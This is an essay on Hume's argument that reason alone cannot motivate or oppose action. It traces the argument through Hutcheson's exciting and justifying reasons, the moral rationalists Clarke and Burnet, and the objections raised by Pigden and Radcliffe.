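# Hume's arguments that reason alone cannot motivate action

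## What did Hume claim, and whom was he arguing against?

In his early work *A Treatise of Human Nature*, published in three volumes in 1739 and 1740, the Scottish philosopher David Hume (1711–1776) argued that reasoning alone never moves anyone to act, and so cannot by itself oppose a passion. He was arguing against the usual view before him, in philosophy and in everyday talk, that reason and passion both motivate people, often in opposite directions, and that a good person follows reason when they conflict.

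In *Of the influencing motives of the will* (Book 2, part 3, section 3, or Treatise 2.3.3), Hume sets out to show that reason by itself is never "a motive to any action of the will" and that it cannot oppose a passion in settling what a person does. The first claim is about starting an action and the second about holding one back, and he derives the second from the first. The word "alone" matters because Hume accepts that thinking changes what people do all the time, by showing them where the things they care about are and how to get them. He denies that it could have this effect on someone who cared about nothing.

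G. J. Mattey, in his notes on *Of the influencing motives of the will*, traces the view Hume opposes to Book 4 of Plato's *Republic* and names the Stoics as the most prominent champions of reason over passion. Mattey also discusses John Locke, who had already accepted that a feeling, people's uneasiness in their present circumstances, generally determines the will. But Locke thought people could suspend the effect of that uneasiness when they realised, by using reason, that acting on it would lead to something worse. If reason alone suspends the effect, Locke's view conflicts with Hume's second claim.

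### Impressions, ideas and passions

Both claims depend on a theory of mind that Hume sets out at the start of the Treatise. He calls everything present to the mind a "perception", and in *Of the Origin of our Ideas* he divides perceptions into impressions and ideas. Impressions are sensations, passions and emotions as they first appear. Ideas are the fainter images of these that people use in thinking. Burning a hand gives an impression, and remembering the burn the next day gives an idea. Impressions are livelier than ideas, though Hume admits that the difference can blur in a fever or in madness. He adds that simple ideas copy simple impressions, which come first, so nobody can form a proper idea of the taste of a pineapple without having tasted one.

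Passions are impressions. In *Division of the subject*, Hume describes how they arise. Something strikes the senses and causes, for example, pain. The mind keeps a copy of the pain, an idea, after the pain has stopped. When this idea returns, it produces a new impression, which may be aversion or fear. Hume calls such new impressions "impressions of reflexion", and they include the passions but not the original pain. In the parallel discussion that opens Book 2, *Division of the Subject*, he gives the example of gout. An attack sets off a long train of grief, hope and fear, which are passions, but the bodily pain that started them is an original impression that arises without any preceding thought.

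He then distinguishes direct passions, which come immediately from pleasure or pain (desire, aversion, grief, joy, hope, fear), from indirect ones such as pride and envy, which need something more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume’s Moral Philosophy*, the direct passions cause intentional action in Hume's theory, along with a group of instincts he classes with them. These instincts include hunger and the wish that good should come to those one loves, and they do not start from any thought of pleasure.

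Hume uses "passion" much more broadly than modern English does. The word covers every desire and aversion, many of which are calm. A calm passion can direct a person's conduct while producing very little felt emotion. In a later essay on the passions, Hume says that a man who is diligent in his profession acts from "a calm desire of riches and a fortune", though other people will describe him as acting from reason. Readers who take "passion" to mean rage or infatuation will find Hume's claims far less plausible than they are.

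### Reason and the will

Hume uses "passion" broadly but "reason" narrowly. His shortest definition of reason is in Book 3, in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*: "Reason is the discovery of truth or falshood." In a section on curiosity, he distinguishes two kinds of truth. One lies in the proportions of ideas considered simply as ideas, and the other in the agreement of ideas with what really exists. Each kind of truth has a corresponding kind of reasoning.

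Demonstrative reasoning compares ideas. It lets people know that two and two make four, or that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees, without observing the world to check. Hume allows only four relations that can be demonstrated this way: resemblance, contrariety, degrees in quality, and proportions in quantity and number. Probable reasoning draws conclusions from experience, above all about causes and effects. Someone who has always found that fire burns, and concludes that this fire will burn too, is using probable reasoning in Hume's sense, even if he is sure of the conclusion and calculates no odds.

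Hume insists that there is no third operation, a substantial assumption that an opponent need not grant. Many people use "reason" to mean an ability to see what is worth doing as well as what is true. They could agree that the ability to find truth motivates nobody, but object that Hume has left out the part of reason that does. Hume knew of this looser usage, and in his essay on the passions he distinguishes reason "in a strict sense", the judgement of truth and falsehood, from what people popularly call reason, which he takes to be a calm passion. So the dispute is partly about whether Hume describes reason correctly, not only about what it can do.

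In *Of liberty and necessity*, Hume defines the will as only "the internal impression we feel and are conscious of" when we knowingly start a new movement of the body or a new thought. It is an immediate effect of pleasure and pain, though not, strictly, a passion. On this definition, the will looks more like something that accompanies action than a faculty that chooses between reason and desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this reading, but cautions that Hume is not explicit about it and may not be consistent. For most purposes, "a motive to the will" can mean whatever gets a person to act intentionally.

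### A worked case

Suppose a woman is about to leave for work and sees dark clouds. She infers from experience, by probable reasoning, that clouds like these bring rain and that an umbrella will keep her dry. She may also use demonstrative reasoning to work out that if the walk takes twenty minutes and the rain looks ten minutes away, she will be out in it for ten. She also hates being cold and wet. On Hume's account, this hatred is a passion, while her inferences belong to reason. Her aversion to getting wet makes her want the umbrella, because she has reasoned that it will keep her dry, and she picks it up. The will is the impression she feels as she knowingly reaches for it.

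Her reasoning does affect her actions. If she notices that the wind is carrying the clouds away, she leaves the umbrella at home, although she dislikes rain as much as ever. But suppose the clouds stay, and her small son agrees with her that it will rain and that an umbrella would keep him dry, but he loves getting drenched. She takes her umbrella and he leaves his at home. Hume would attribute the difference to how each of them feels about getting wet, since they share the same beliefs.

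Reasoning can also help arouse the passion. In Book 3 Hume says that reason influences conduct in only two ways: it "excites a passion" by informing a person that a proper object of that passion exists, or it discovers the means of acting on a passion. The woman was not worrying about rain at breakfast, but she began to when she inferred that it was coming. Hume can accept this because he thinks the inference would not have moved her if she had been indifferent to getting soaked.

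The umbrella example illustrates the division of labour but cannot prove that it holds everywhere. Hume's main opponents in Book 3 thought that truths about the weather move people only when they want something, but that truths about right and wrong can move people by themselves.

### The moral rationalists

Moral rationalism is the view that reason discovers right and wrong, and that acting rightly means conforming to reason. Samuel Clarke (1675–1729) was one of its leading defenders. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume*, Clarke held that morality consists in necessary and eternal relations between things. For example, he thought the relation between one rational being and another who is innocent of any wrong makes it fit for the first to preserve the second's life and unfit to take it without justification. Denying this would be as irrational as denying that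 three times three is nine. As evidence, he said that nearly everybody agrees to both.

Clarke made two claims that can be held independently, and Hume rejects both. The first is that people discover what is right by reasoning. The second, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, is that the rationality of a right action is itself what obliges people to do it.

Hume is harsher on William Wollaston. Without naming him, he attacks in a long footnote the theory of "a late author" who traced all guilt to a kind of falsehood. Hume shifts between two versions of the theory. In one, an action is wrong because it leads other people to false conclusions. In the other, the action itself amounts to a false statement. A man who uses another's goods as his own declares, in a way, that they are his, and an ungrateful man denies, in a way, that he ever received a favour. The second version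 is more interesting, because if an action could be false, reason could judge it. Hume directs most of his ridicule at the first, pointing out that it implies an adulterer who closed the shutters would have done nothing wrong. Hume was an opponent of the theory, so it would be unwise to judge Wollaston by his summary.

Hume's claim about motivation threatened rationalists such as Clarke, who put the unfitness of murder on a level with the truths of arithmetic. Knowing arithmetic isn't expected to move anyone to act, yet the rationalists held that the eternal fitnesses oblige every rational being, even God, and Hume says they supposed them to direct the will of any well-ordered mind. He replies, "'Tis one thing to know virtue, and another to conform the will to it." A rationalist therefore has to show a necessary connection between grasping these fitnesses and being moved by them. If reasoning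 alone moves nobody, there is no such connection, and the influence that morality plainly has on people must come at least partly from something else. Book 3 turns this thought into an argument against rationalism. A rationalist could reply that reason discovers duties, while a separate desire to do one's duty gets people to perform them. But then a rational being without that desire could know its whole duty and remain unmoved, which is far from what Clarke wanted.

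### Three questions

Hume's discussion runs together three questions that are easier to judge one at a time:

- What moves people to act? This is a question about causes, and an answer belongs to psychology.
- What is it reasonable to do? This asks for a standard by which to assess an action or a preference, whatever caused it.
- What is a moral judgement? It might be a belief, true or false like other beliefs, or a feeling, or some combination of the two.

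The woman with the umbrella might want to stay dry, know that it will rain, and still walk out without it. The first question is what caused her to leave it. The second is whether she was being unreasonable, which a complete causal history would not obviously settle. She might instead have no umbrella, see a colleague's in the stand, and think that it would be wrong to take it. The third question is what sort of state that thought is.

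An answer to one of these questions does not by itself determine the answers to the others. A philosopher might accept that every action needs a desire behind it and still hold that some desires are unreasonable. Another might hold that moral judgements are ordinary beliefs and that people can therefore make them without being motivated at all. Scholars also disagree about which combination of answers Hume held. On the second question, they dispute whether he thought reason requires people to take the means to their ends or places no requirements on action at all. On the third, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies four readings with serious textual support.

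His most famous sentence, "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions", mixes the two questions. The "is" belongs to the first and the "ought" seems to belong to the second, though the two claims he announces at the start of the section are both about causes. Mattey finds the "ought" puzzling and suggests that Hume may mean only that people ought to regard reason as a slave, given that inference is all it does. This charitable reading would keep the sentence within the first question, but Hume's wording does not require it.

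### The texts

Books 1 and 2 of the Treatise, on the understanding and the passions, appeared in 1739. In a notice at the front, Hume explained that these two subjects make a complete chain of reasoning by themselves, and that he would go on to morals if the public liked the books. Book 3, *Of Morals*, followed in 1740. In its *Advertisement*, Hume told readers that it is "in some measure independent" of the other two and that they need not work through all the abstract reasoning in them. This is a little misleading where motivation is concerned, because the case against the rationalists in Book 3 takes its central premise, that reason alone has no influence on action, from Treatise 2.3.3, which Hume cites in a footnote.

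Hume's *Treatise* did not sell as he had hoped. In 1751 he published a shorter and more readable work on ethics, *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (the moral Enquiry), which Jonathan Bennett has put into modern English as *An Enquiry into the Sources of Morals*. In a later notice, in Bennett's version, Hume explains that he planned the *Treatise* before he left college, published it too early, and then reworked all of it in the two Enquiries and the *Dissertation on the Passions*, hoping to correct some faults in the reasoning and more in the writing.

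In the reworking, Hume kept his doctrine about reason but cut back the arguments for it. In *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to the moral Enquiry, he still writes that reason, "being cool and disengaged, is no motive to action". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that he asserts this there without argument, which is nearly right. He keeps the remark that people indifferent to an end would be indifferent to the means, and he adds a passage on ultimate ends, things people want for their own sake, where he holds that no one can give a reason for hating pain. But he no longer goes through the two kinds of reasoning to show that neither produces an impulse, and he drops the argument that passions cannot conflict with reason because they are not copies of anything. He may have lost confidence in these arguments, or he may equally have thought them too hard for his new readers,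 since the same appendix opens with a worry about "intricate speculations, which are unfit for moral discourses". The *Dissertation* keeps a three-sentence paragraph on the two kinds of reasoning.

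## What had Hutcheson already argued about reasons for action?

Francis Hutcheson argued in *Illustrations upon the Moral Sense* (1728) that no truth can move a person to act unless that person already has some desire or affection. The book appeared eleven years before the first books of Hume's *Treatise*. Hutcheson (1694–1746) was an Irish-born philosopher who later taught at Glasgow. Like Hume, he was arguing against Clarke's followers, and he defined reason narrowly, as "our Power of finding out true Propositions".

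### Exciting and justifying reasons

Hutcheson distinguished two kinds of reason for an action. An exciting reason is a truth that explains what moved the agent. A man who loves luxury, for example, pursues wealth because wealth buys pleasures. A justifying reason is a truth that leads people to approve of the action. People approve of risking one's life in a just war because doing so tends to preserve one's honest countrymen, or shows public spirit.

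A truth can excite someone to act without justifying the action. The fact that wealth buys pleasures moves a luxurious man to pursue wealth, but nobody thinks better of him for it, and Hutcheson's reason against luxury is that it shows "a selfish base Temper". A truth can also both excite and justify, as when a benevolent soldier fights because it helps his country and other people approve of him for that. Hutcheson argues that neither kind of reason is sufficient by itself. Exciting reasons presuppose affections or instincts, and justifying reasons presuppose a moral sense, which is a capacity, distinct from reason, to feel approval or disapproval of characters and actions.

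### Why exciting reasons need affections

His argument about exciting reasons has four steps:

1. In every calm, rational action the agent desires or intends some end.
2. Nobody can intend an end without some affection.
3. A truth can move someone towards a subordinate end, something wanted as a means, by showing that it serves an ultimate end.
4. If ultimate ends needed exciting reasons too, there would be no ultimate ends, and people would want one thing for the sake of another in an infinite series.

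Hutcheson argued that a chain of exciting reasons stops at something the agent wants without a further reason, and that every reason in the chain depends on that want. A man can explain that he desires wealth because it brings pleasure and ease, but he can give no further reason for desiring pleasure. A soldier risks his life for the happiness of his country, and he serves his country because it is a valuable part of mankind. If his affections really are disinterested, he can give no exciting reason for wanting mankind to be happy.

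Hutcheson thinks people have many ultimate ends, so these chains of reasons do not all lead to the same one. He thinks a person who wants grapes does not want them as a contribution to the greatest possible sum of happiness.

The argument depends mostly on its second step. Hutcheson supports this step by saying that all affections fall under self-love, self-hatred (if there is such a thing), benevolence and malice, and that no end can come before all of these. The list looks too short. He later mentions a man "who has no desire of Heaps" and so no wish to pile up stones. Another man might have that desire, and it isn't obvious where it would belong on the list. But the argument needs only the weaker claim that every end depends on some affection.

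Hutcheson then considers whether the truth that human nature contains an instinct to pursue happiness could be an exciting reason for desiring it. He agrees that this is true but denies that it moves anyone. It is also true that rhubarb, then a common medicine, strengthens the stomach, but a quality in the rhubarb has this effect, not the proposition "rhubarb strengthens the stomach." Similarly, the instinct moves a man, not his knowledge that he has it.

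The rhubarb comparison rules out little more than the idea that propositions themselves move people. Rationalists think instead that a person's grasp of a proposition can move him. The comparison leaves this possibility open, because that grasp, like an instinct, is a state of mind.

Hutcheson's treatment of public good is more persuasive. Suppose someone says that the happiness of a hundred people is a greater quantity than the happiness of one, and that this truth gives everybody a reason to pursue it. Hutcheson replies that this truth will not move a man who has no affection for other people, just as the truth that a hundred stones are more than one will not move him to pile up stones. A similar reply applies to appeals to God. If people promote the public good because God wills it, one can ask why they do what God wills. If they do it because God will reward them, they act from self-love,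 and if they do it because God has been good to them, they act from an instinct of gratitude.

### Why justifying reasons need a moral sense

Hutcheson argues that showing an action to be an effective means to an end does not justify it, since the worst actions can be effective. He concludes that justifying reasons must concern ends, and ultimately ends wanted for their own sake. But he says he can find no truth that makes people approve of pursuing the public good, just as he could find none that makes them like a pleasant fruit.

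Hutcheson considers the suggestion that it is best that all should be happy. If "best" means morally best, the explanation is circular. If it means happiest, one can ask for whom. Only someone who already has a sense or affection that favours the happiness of others would approve of a state because it is happiest for the whole system. If people approved of it as happiest for themselves, they would be approving of private advantage, not of reasonableness. Hutcheson thinks this last account is intelligible but false, because even a criminal may approve of his own just sentence.

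Hutcheson argues that conformity to truth cannot distinguish good actions from wicked ones. Every true proposition conforms to its object, and there are as many truths about wicked actions as about good ones. It is true that protecting property encourages industry, and equally true that robbery discourages it. He accepts that an action is virtuous only if it is true that it is virtuous, but points out that by the same standard sweetness would consist in conformity to reason, since only what is truly sweet is sweet.

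These arguments refute a crude theory that few rationalists would have recognised as their own. Clarke meant that some actions fit the relations between people while other actions do not, and describing a robbery accurately does not make it fitting. Hutcheson knew that his opponents might mean something else by conformity to reason, and he asked them to explain what they meant.

### The exchange with Burnet

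In 1725 Hutcheson defended the moral sense in *An Inquiry into the Original of Our Ideas of Beauty and Virtue*. A favourable review in the *London Journal* provoked a reply from Gilbert Burnet (1690–1726), a clergyman and follower of Clarke. Between April and December the paper printed five letters by Burnet and three by Hutcheson, all under pen names.

Burnet worried that the pleasure of moral approval might mislead him. In a letter quoted in Boeker's *Hutcheson and his Critics and Opponents on the Moral Sense* (2022), he asked for "some further test" of whether his moral sense was right, and said that without one he could not enjoy its pleasures "without a secret uneasiness". On 31 July he argued that people call their affections reasonable because those affections prompt them to do what reason already approves. He concluded that reason must be a standard that comes before any sense or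 affection.

In the *Illustrations*, Hutcheson answers the worry that the moral sense can err. Sight and taste mislead people too, and people use reasoning to correct them, but nobody concludes that colour or sweetness consists in conformity to reason. A compassionate man may think an execution cruel until he reasons about the good it does, and then the same moral sense may lead him to approve. This is a good reply to the demand for a test, but it does not show that Burnet is wrong about where the standard comes from.

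Hutcheson first distinguished exciting from justifying reasons in his letter of 9 October 1725, replying to Burnet. Tilley (2012), in *Exciting Reasons and Moral Rationalism in Hutcheson’s Illustrations upon the Moral Sense*, uses this history to solve a puzzle about Hutcheson's argument. Hutcheson says he will show that rationalist formulas, such as "virtue is conformity to reason", make sense only if people have a moral sense. His discussion of justifying reasons plainly contributes to this, but it is unclear how the fact that people need desires in order to act could show that moral ideas come from a sense.

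Tilley reads Hutcheson's passage on exciting reasons mainly as a rebuttal of Burnet's argument for a prior standard, not as a premise in the critique of rationalism. Burnet had claimed that reason can recommend an action, and so lead someone to do it, even if the action satisfies no existing desire. Hutcheson says in his preface that Burnet's letters first prompted the work and that he has tried to answer all of Burnet's objections. He also quotes an argument very like Burnet's just before he introduces the distinction between exciting and justifying reasons.

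Tilley considers the rival suggestion that Hutcheson wanted to refute the idea that an action is virtuous because there are exciting reasons for it. That idea is obviously false, but Hutcheson never says so in the passage. He does say twice that the crude theory about truth is false. Tilley grants that arguments of this sort can't be conclusive. But his main point is hard to reject, because a rationalist could accept everything Hutcheson says about exciting reasons and still believe that reason discovers right and wrong.

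### Could reason stop the regress?

Burnet's reply to the regress of ends resembles what Thomas Reid later said against Hume. Burnet agreed that the reasons must stop somewhere. But he thought that when we trace a moral claim back through reason, "we reach a principle, which is self-evident and certainly demonstrable" (quoted in Boeker), whereas tracing it back to a natural affection leads to something unproved. He probably had in mind a principle like the one he mentions in the letter of 31 July, that it is reasonable to care more about the happiness of many than about the happiness of a few.

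The regress argument does not refute this. It shows that not everything can be wanted for the sake of something else. (Hutcheson overlooks that the chain could be a circle, but a man who wanted money only for his health, and health only to earn money, would have no evident reason to want either.) But the argument does not show whether the chain stops at a desire or at a self-evident truth. Proofs in geometry stop at axioms that nobody can prove, and few people conclude that reason plays no part in accepting them.

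Hutcheson's comparison with stones does not settle the dispute either. Burnet could agree that knowing a hundred is more than one does not move people, but his principle is about what it is reasonable to care about. Hutcheson would have to show that someone could fully understand this principle and remain unmoved without any failure of reason, and he assumes this more than he argues for it. Burnet's position also has a difficulty. He uses self-evidence to explain how people can be certain of moral truths, but a truth may be certain and need no further justification without moving anybody.

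Hutcheson does better in a footnote added in the third edition, against the rationalist John Balguy (1686–1748). Balguy had asked whether a kind disposition in God is better than its contrary. If it is, he argued, the reason it is better must be the foundation of moral goodness, and if there is no reason, God acts from "a blind unaccountable Impulse". Hutcheson replies that a being who knows his end and chooses the best means to it is not acting blindly. If willing any end without a prior reason counts as blind, then everyone desires happiness blindly. A God who wills what is fit would also will it blindly, unless he has a reason to will what is fit rather than what is unfit. That reason would need another, and so on.

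This means the regress applies to the rationalists too, because their chain of ends must also stop at a disposition to will what the understanding finds fit. Balguy's side could answer that having this disposition is part of being rational, whereas a rational being might lack benevolence. But then both sides accept an unexplained disposition and disagree about whether it belongs to reason, which the regress can't settle.

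It is also somewhat unclear how many rationalists held the view that Hutcheson attacks. Eggers observes in *Moral motivation in early 18th century moral rationalism* that scholars have paid much less attention to these writers' claims about motivation than to Kant's. Tilley is confident that Burnet thought moral perceptions could move people without a prior desire, but he finds the evidence about Clarke inconclusive and no evidence that Wollaston held this view. Clarke did write, in a passage that Boeker quotes, that the wills of intelligent beings "must needs be determined to act accordingly" when they know what is fit. This sounds like Burnet's view, although Clarke does not say there whether a desire helps.

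### Motivating and normative reasons

Philosophers today distinguish motivating reasons, the considerations on which someone acts, from normative reasons, which count in favour of an action whether or not they move anyone. A woman who takes her umbrella because she thinks it will rain has a motivating reason, even if the sky clears. If a pipe is leaking over the office door without her knowing, she also has a normative reason to take the umbrella, but it plays no part in her decision.

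Hutcheson's distinction between exciting and justifying reasons only loosely matches the modern one between motivating and normative reasons, although Tilley says that the modern concept of a motivating reason descends directly from Hutcheson's discussion. Hutcheson's exciting reasons are truths, but people are often motivated by falsehoods. Tilley also argues that exciting reasons are a kind of normative reason. If a woman ignores facts that show how to get what she wants, they fail to excite her because she is reasoning badly, and they still count in favor of the action. Tilley offers this as a charitable reading, and it fits somewhat awkwardly with Hutcheson's text, which defines these reasons by what excites the agent.

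Justifying reasons fit the modern scheme even less well, because Hutcheson defines them by the moral approval they produce. A man's toothache is a normative reason for him to see a dentist, but nobody morally approves of him for going, so Hutcheson would have to class it as an exciting reason. Even if he is right that exciting reasons need affections, it would take a separate argument to show that normative reasons also depend on the agent's desires.

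### What Hume took over and what he added

Scholars disagree about how much Hutcheson influenced Hume's moral theory, but his influence on Hume's account of reasons for action looks large. Both philosophers confine reason to discovering truth. They hold that it can find the means to people's ends but does not supply the ultimate ends.

Hume gives his version of the regress in Appendix 1 of the moral *Enquiry*. A man who is asked why he exercises will say that he wants to keep his health. If asked why he wants health, he will say that sickness is painful, but he can give no reason why he hates pain. He might instead say that he needs health for his work, that he works to get money, and that money is the instrument of pleasure. The questions must stop there too, and Hutcheson's example of the luxurious man also ends with pleasure.

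Hume then says that something must be desirable on its own account, "because of its immediate accord or agreement with human sentiment and affection". The regress supports the claim but not the explanation, so his version has the same gap as Hutcheson's. Hume also extends the argument to virtue, saying that since it is desirable on its own account, it must touch some sentiment. Hutcheson had treated what moves people and what they approve of in two separate arguments, which Hume combines here.

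In the *Treatise* Hume had relied instead on the inertness argument, which is meant to show that neither kind of reasoning can produce an impulse to act. If it works, it supplies what the regress argument leaves out. Hutcheson had mocked the "confused Harangues" that treat reason and passion as rival principles of action, and had described how a desire for a greater good can stop a desire for a smaller one. Hume went further and claimed that, in general, reason alone can never oppose a passion.

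Hume's largest addition was to use the claim that reason alone cannot motivate action as a premise against moral rationalism, which on Tilley's reading Hutcheson had not done. Hume's argument requires moral approval to have some influence on action. Hutcheson had classed approval as a sensation and not a desire, and Tilley thinks Hutcheson never satisfactorily explained how it could lead anyone to act.

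## Why can reasoning not produce or oppose a motive?

Hume argues that reasoning only discovers how things are related, and that such a discovery does not move anyone who is indifferent to those things. He adds that if reasoning cannot create an impulse to act, it cannot hold one back either. Hutcheson's regress left open whether reason could give people their ultimate ends, but Hume's argument would rule that out, because a new end brings a new impulse.

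### The inertness argument in steps

Hume gives the argument in three paragraphs (Treatise 2.3.3.2–4) and does not number his premises, but they come to something like this:

1. All reasoning is either demonstrative or causal.
2. Demonstrative reasoning influences action only by guiding judgements about causes and effects.
3. Causal reasoning discovers that one thing causes another.
4. This discovery does not move a person who is indifferent to both the cause and the effect.
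5. So when causal reasoning influences an action, the impulse comes from elsewhere and the reasoning only directs it.
6. So reason alone never produces an action or a volition (an act of will).
7. Only a contrary impulse can oppose the impulse of a passion.
8. Any impulse that can oppose a passion could produce a volition if it operated alone.
9. So reason alone can never oppose a passion.

Hume supports step 2 with the example of a merchant who adds up his accounts with another person. The addition is demonstrative reasoning, but the merchant wants the total only to learn what sum will have the same effect, in paying his debt or going to market, as all the separate items together.

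Hume also argues more briefly for step 2 that demonstration deals with ideas, while the will deals with realities. This argument is weak because working through a proof is a real event in someone's mind, and that event can have effects even if the proof is about abstract things like triangles.

In *If Not Non-Cognitivism, Then What?*, Pigden describes how Euclid's geometry strongly affected Bertrand Russell and Thomas Hobbes. Russell began Euclid at eleven and found it as dazzling as first love. Hobbes, at forty, came across a copy open at Pythagoras's theorem, swore the theorem was impossible, and followed the proof back through earlier ones until it convinced him. Both men acquired new desires. Russell wanted to prove the axioms as well as the theorems, and Hobbes wanted to square the circle and establish a deductive science of politics. Pigden argues that neither man wanted these things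 as a means to something he already wanted.

Hume could answer that the proofs gave Russell and Hobbes pleasure and the pleasure produced their desires. But then demonstration influenced their lives without first guiding a judgement about causes, so step 2 is false as Hume states it. I doubt that this weakens his argument much. Most people who read Euclid do not fall in love with geometry, and Pigden agrees that Russell and Hobbes must have had an unusual disposition to react as they did.

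Causal reasoning has a more obvious influence on action. Hume says that when people expect pleasure or pain from an object, they feel desire or aversion towards it, and this emotion then spreads to the object's causes and effects. Suppose a woman wants to swim in the sea. When she learns that a train goes to the coast, she wants a train ticket. If she then hears that the trains have stopped, she wants a bus ticket instead. Her reasoning changes what she does, but she wants to swim throughout. If she cared about neither the coast nor trains, it would not matter to her whether trains go there.

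### The opposition step

Steps 7 to 9 extend the argument from starting an action to preventing one. To hold a man back from a third drink, reason would have to push against his desire for it. A push that could hold him back could also have moved him if he had no desire to drink. Since reason cannot move anyone by itself, Hume concludes that something else must be holding him back, usually a calm passion that people mistake for reason.

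A review of Elizabeth Radcliffe's book *Hume, Passion, and Action* locates Hume's originality mainly in his argument that reason needs the help of some inclination to control a passion. According to the review, Radcliffe shows that many earlier writers, even rationalists such as Clarke and Ralph Cudworth, already thought that reason needs such help to arouse a passion. (Tilley was less sure about Clarke.)

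Hume seems to picture impulses as forces pushing on a body, but this picture does not support step 8. A car's brakes can stop it but could never set it moving. The power Locke describes, to suspend a desire while one thinks, would work like a brake. Hume's remark that reason cannot "keep the mind in suspence a moment" reads like a reply to Locke, but it does not explain why such a power is impossible.

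Hume's best answer is that stopping to think is something people do on purpose. A man who puts down his glass to think about tomorrow morning has acted, and his action needs a motive like any other. Reason could then suspend his desire only by producing an action, which step 6 rules out. This saves the opposition step in cases of deliberate restraint, but that step now depends on step 6 rather than on the comparison with forces.

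Reason can also end a passion by correcting a mistaken belief. In Hume's example, a man longs for a fruit because he thinks it delicious, and stops longing for it when someone convinces him that he is mistaken. Hume does not count this as opposition, because no contrary impulse acts against the passion. The distinction is fair, but it leaves reason a lot of influence, since reason can remove any passion that depends on a mistake. Hume denies only that reason can resist a passion that remains after the mistake is corrected.

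### Are there only two kinds of reasoning?

Step 1 depends on Hume's account of relations in Book 1. He thinks all reasoning consists in comparing things and discovering how they are related. The *Overview of Treatise Book 1 Part 3, Sections 1-10* explains that he lists seven kinds of relation. Demonstration deals with the four that depend entirely on the ideas compared. The other three are identity, relations of time and place, and causation. Hume holds that only causation lets people infer the existence of something they do not perceive, so for him reasoning about the world is causal reasoning.

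An opponent could say that the list of relations is incomplete because it omits the fitness of an action to a situation, or could deny that all reasoning discovers relations. The swimmer might reason, "I want to get to the coast, I can't get there without a ticket, so I'll buy one." This reasoning seems to end in a decision. Hume would split it into a causal inference and a desire that spreads from the swim to the ticket, but he does not show that this is the only possible description.

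Step 1 is therefore more effective against rationalists like Clarke than against anyone who gives reason a separate, practical use. Clarke had compared moral truths with arithmetic, so he had little ground to object when Hume treated them as candidates for demonstration.

### What does it mean to be indifferent?

The argument depends most on step 4, where "indifferent" can mean two things. If it means that a person has no tendency at all to be moved by the cause or the effect, step 4 is true by definition, but it shows only that anyone moved by learning of the causal connection must already have had such a tendency. If it means that the person currently has no desire for or aversion to either, step 4 would show that causal knowledge motivates only with the help of an existing passion, but it would no longer be obviously true.

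Pigden's counterexample is a man watching *The Simpsons* who starts to want beer when he learns that there is some in the fridge. He was already susceptible to beer's attractions, but he had no desire for it until then. Pigden says that such a man has a disposition to acquire a desire, and he compares it to a taste for chocolate. People with that taste want chocolate when they see or smell it, without wanting it all day.

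A defender of Hume might say that the man already had a standing desire for pleasant drinks. But without separate evidence of that desire, this only gives the disposition another name. The same doubt applies to the woman with the umbrella and her son. They had the same beliefs and acted differently, so something else about them must have differed, but it need not have been a desire that either already had.

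None of this shows that reason can move people by itself, since a taste for beer is not part of reason, and another man could hear the same news and stay on the sofa. If Pigden is right, Hume can still say that reason needs help, but not that the help must always come from an existing passion. It isn't clear that Hume wanted to make that stronger claim. He writes that aversion arises from the prospect of pain, which looks very much like a belief about the future.

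### Could Hume know in advance that beliefs do not cause passions?

Hume cannot settle the question by pointing out that beliefs and passions are very different, because his theory of causation in Book 1 includes the principle that "Any thing may produce any thing." He means that nobody can tell what causes what just by thinking about the things involved. Without experience, we could not rule out that the belief that it is raining might by itself produce an urge to dance.

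Radcliffe, in *Hume on the Nature of Morality* (2022), discusses this principle alongside a related premise in Book 3, that an active principle cannot be founded on an inactive one. She replies that Hume does not mean that anything actually does cause anything, and that he draws the premise from experience. The same reply can be made here, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes the inertness argument as largely empirical.

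I think this is the right defence, but it makes the argument weaker than Hume's language suggests. He promises to "prove" that reason alone is never a motive, and he calls it impossible for reason to withstand a passion. If his evidence is experience, he is generalising from the example of a merchant and some remarks about what is obvious. One clear case of a belief producing a passion by itself would count against that generalisation, and Hume seems to describe many such cases in Book 1.

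### Believed pleasures and pains

In *Of the influence of belief* (Treatise 1.3.10), Hume asks why some thoughts of pleasure and pain move people and others do not. Actual pleasures and pains always move people. If nothing else did, people would foresee disasters but have no impulse to avoid them. But if every thought of pain had the same effect, people would never have a moment's peace, since images of good and bad things are always passing through the mind.

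Hume's solution is that belief gives an idea its influence. An idle fiction has none, but the idea of a pain that someone believes is coming affects him much as a present pain does, though less strongly. Hume thinks this is because a belief is just a livelier idea, close enough to an impression to have similar effects. He says this helps explain how "our reasonings from causation are able to operate on the will and passions".

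Suppose a man enjoys smoking and has never worried about it. His doctor shows him the evidence that smoking causes cancer, and he infers that he may die painfully. He becomes afraid and throws his cigarettes away, though he still wants one. According to *Of the influence of belief*, his fear came from a believed idea of pain, and he reached that belief by causal reasoning. So reasoning seems to have given him a motive strong enough to overcome his craving.

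Hume could reply that the man's fear, not his belief, made him throw the packet away, so every action would still have a passion behind it. Pigden explains that this is not enough, because if reasoning produces a belief, and the belief produces a passion without help from another passion, the belief still causes the action indirectly, as its grandparent rather than its parent. In 2.3.3 Hume accepts that if a contrary impulse ever arose from reason, reason would have an original influence on the will. So he has to deny that the smoker's fear arises from reason, and whether he can depends on what he means by "reason alone".

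### Three meanings of "reason alone"

"Reason" could mean the beliefs people reach by reasoning, the process of reasoning, or the faculty that does the reasoning. Each meaning leads to a different account of the smoker.

On the traditional reading, Hume means that beliefs alone do not motivate. Radcliffe defends this reading and argues that the prospect of pleasure gets its force from pleasure a person has already felt. Someone who has enjoyed a cold drink on a hot day comes to want drinks like it, and when she infers that a new drink has the same qualities, her desire extends to it. The smoker has never had cancer, but past pain has left him with an aversion to more of it, and the doctor's evidence directs this aversion towards cigarettes. Hume also counts the love of life as an instinct, so the smoker has a second passion that his belief can direct. Pigden rejects the general thesis but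 agrees about this sort of case, saying that warnings on cigarette packets work only because people want not to die.

This is a natural account of the smoker, but it fits *Of the influence of belief* less well. Hume does not mention an existing aversion there, and he attributes the belief's influence to the liveliness of the idea. The man's pain is also over, so if it affects him now through his memory of it, an idea is moving him after all. Radcliffe's account requires him to have kept an aversion to pain through all his years of contented smoking. He probably did, but Hume does not say that such beliefs always work this way.

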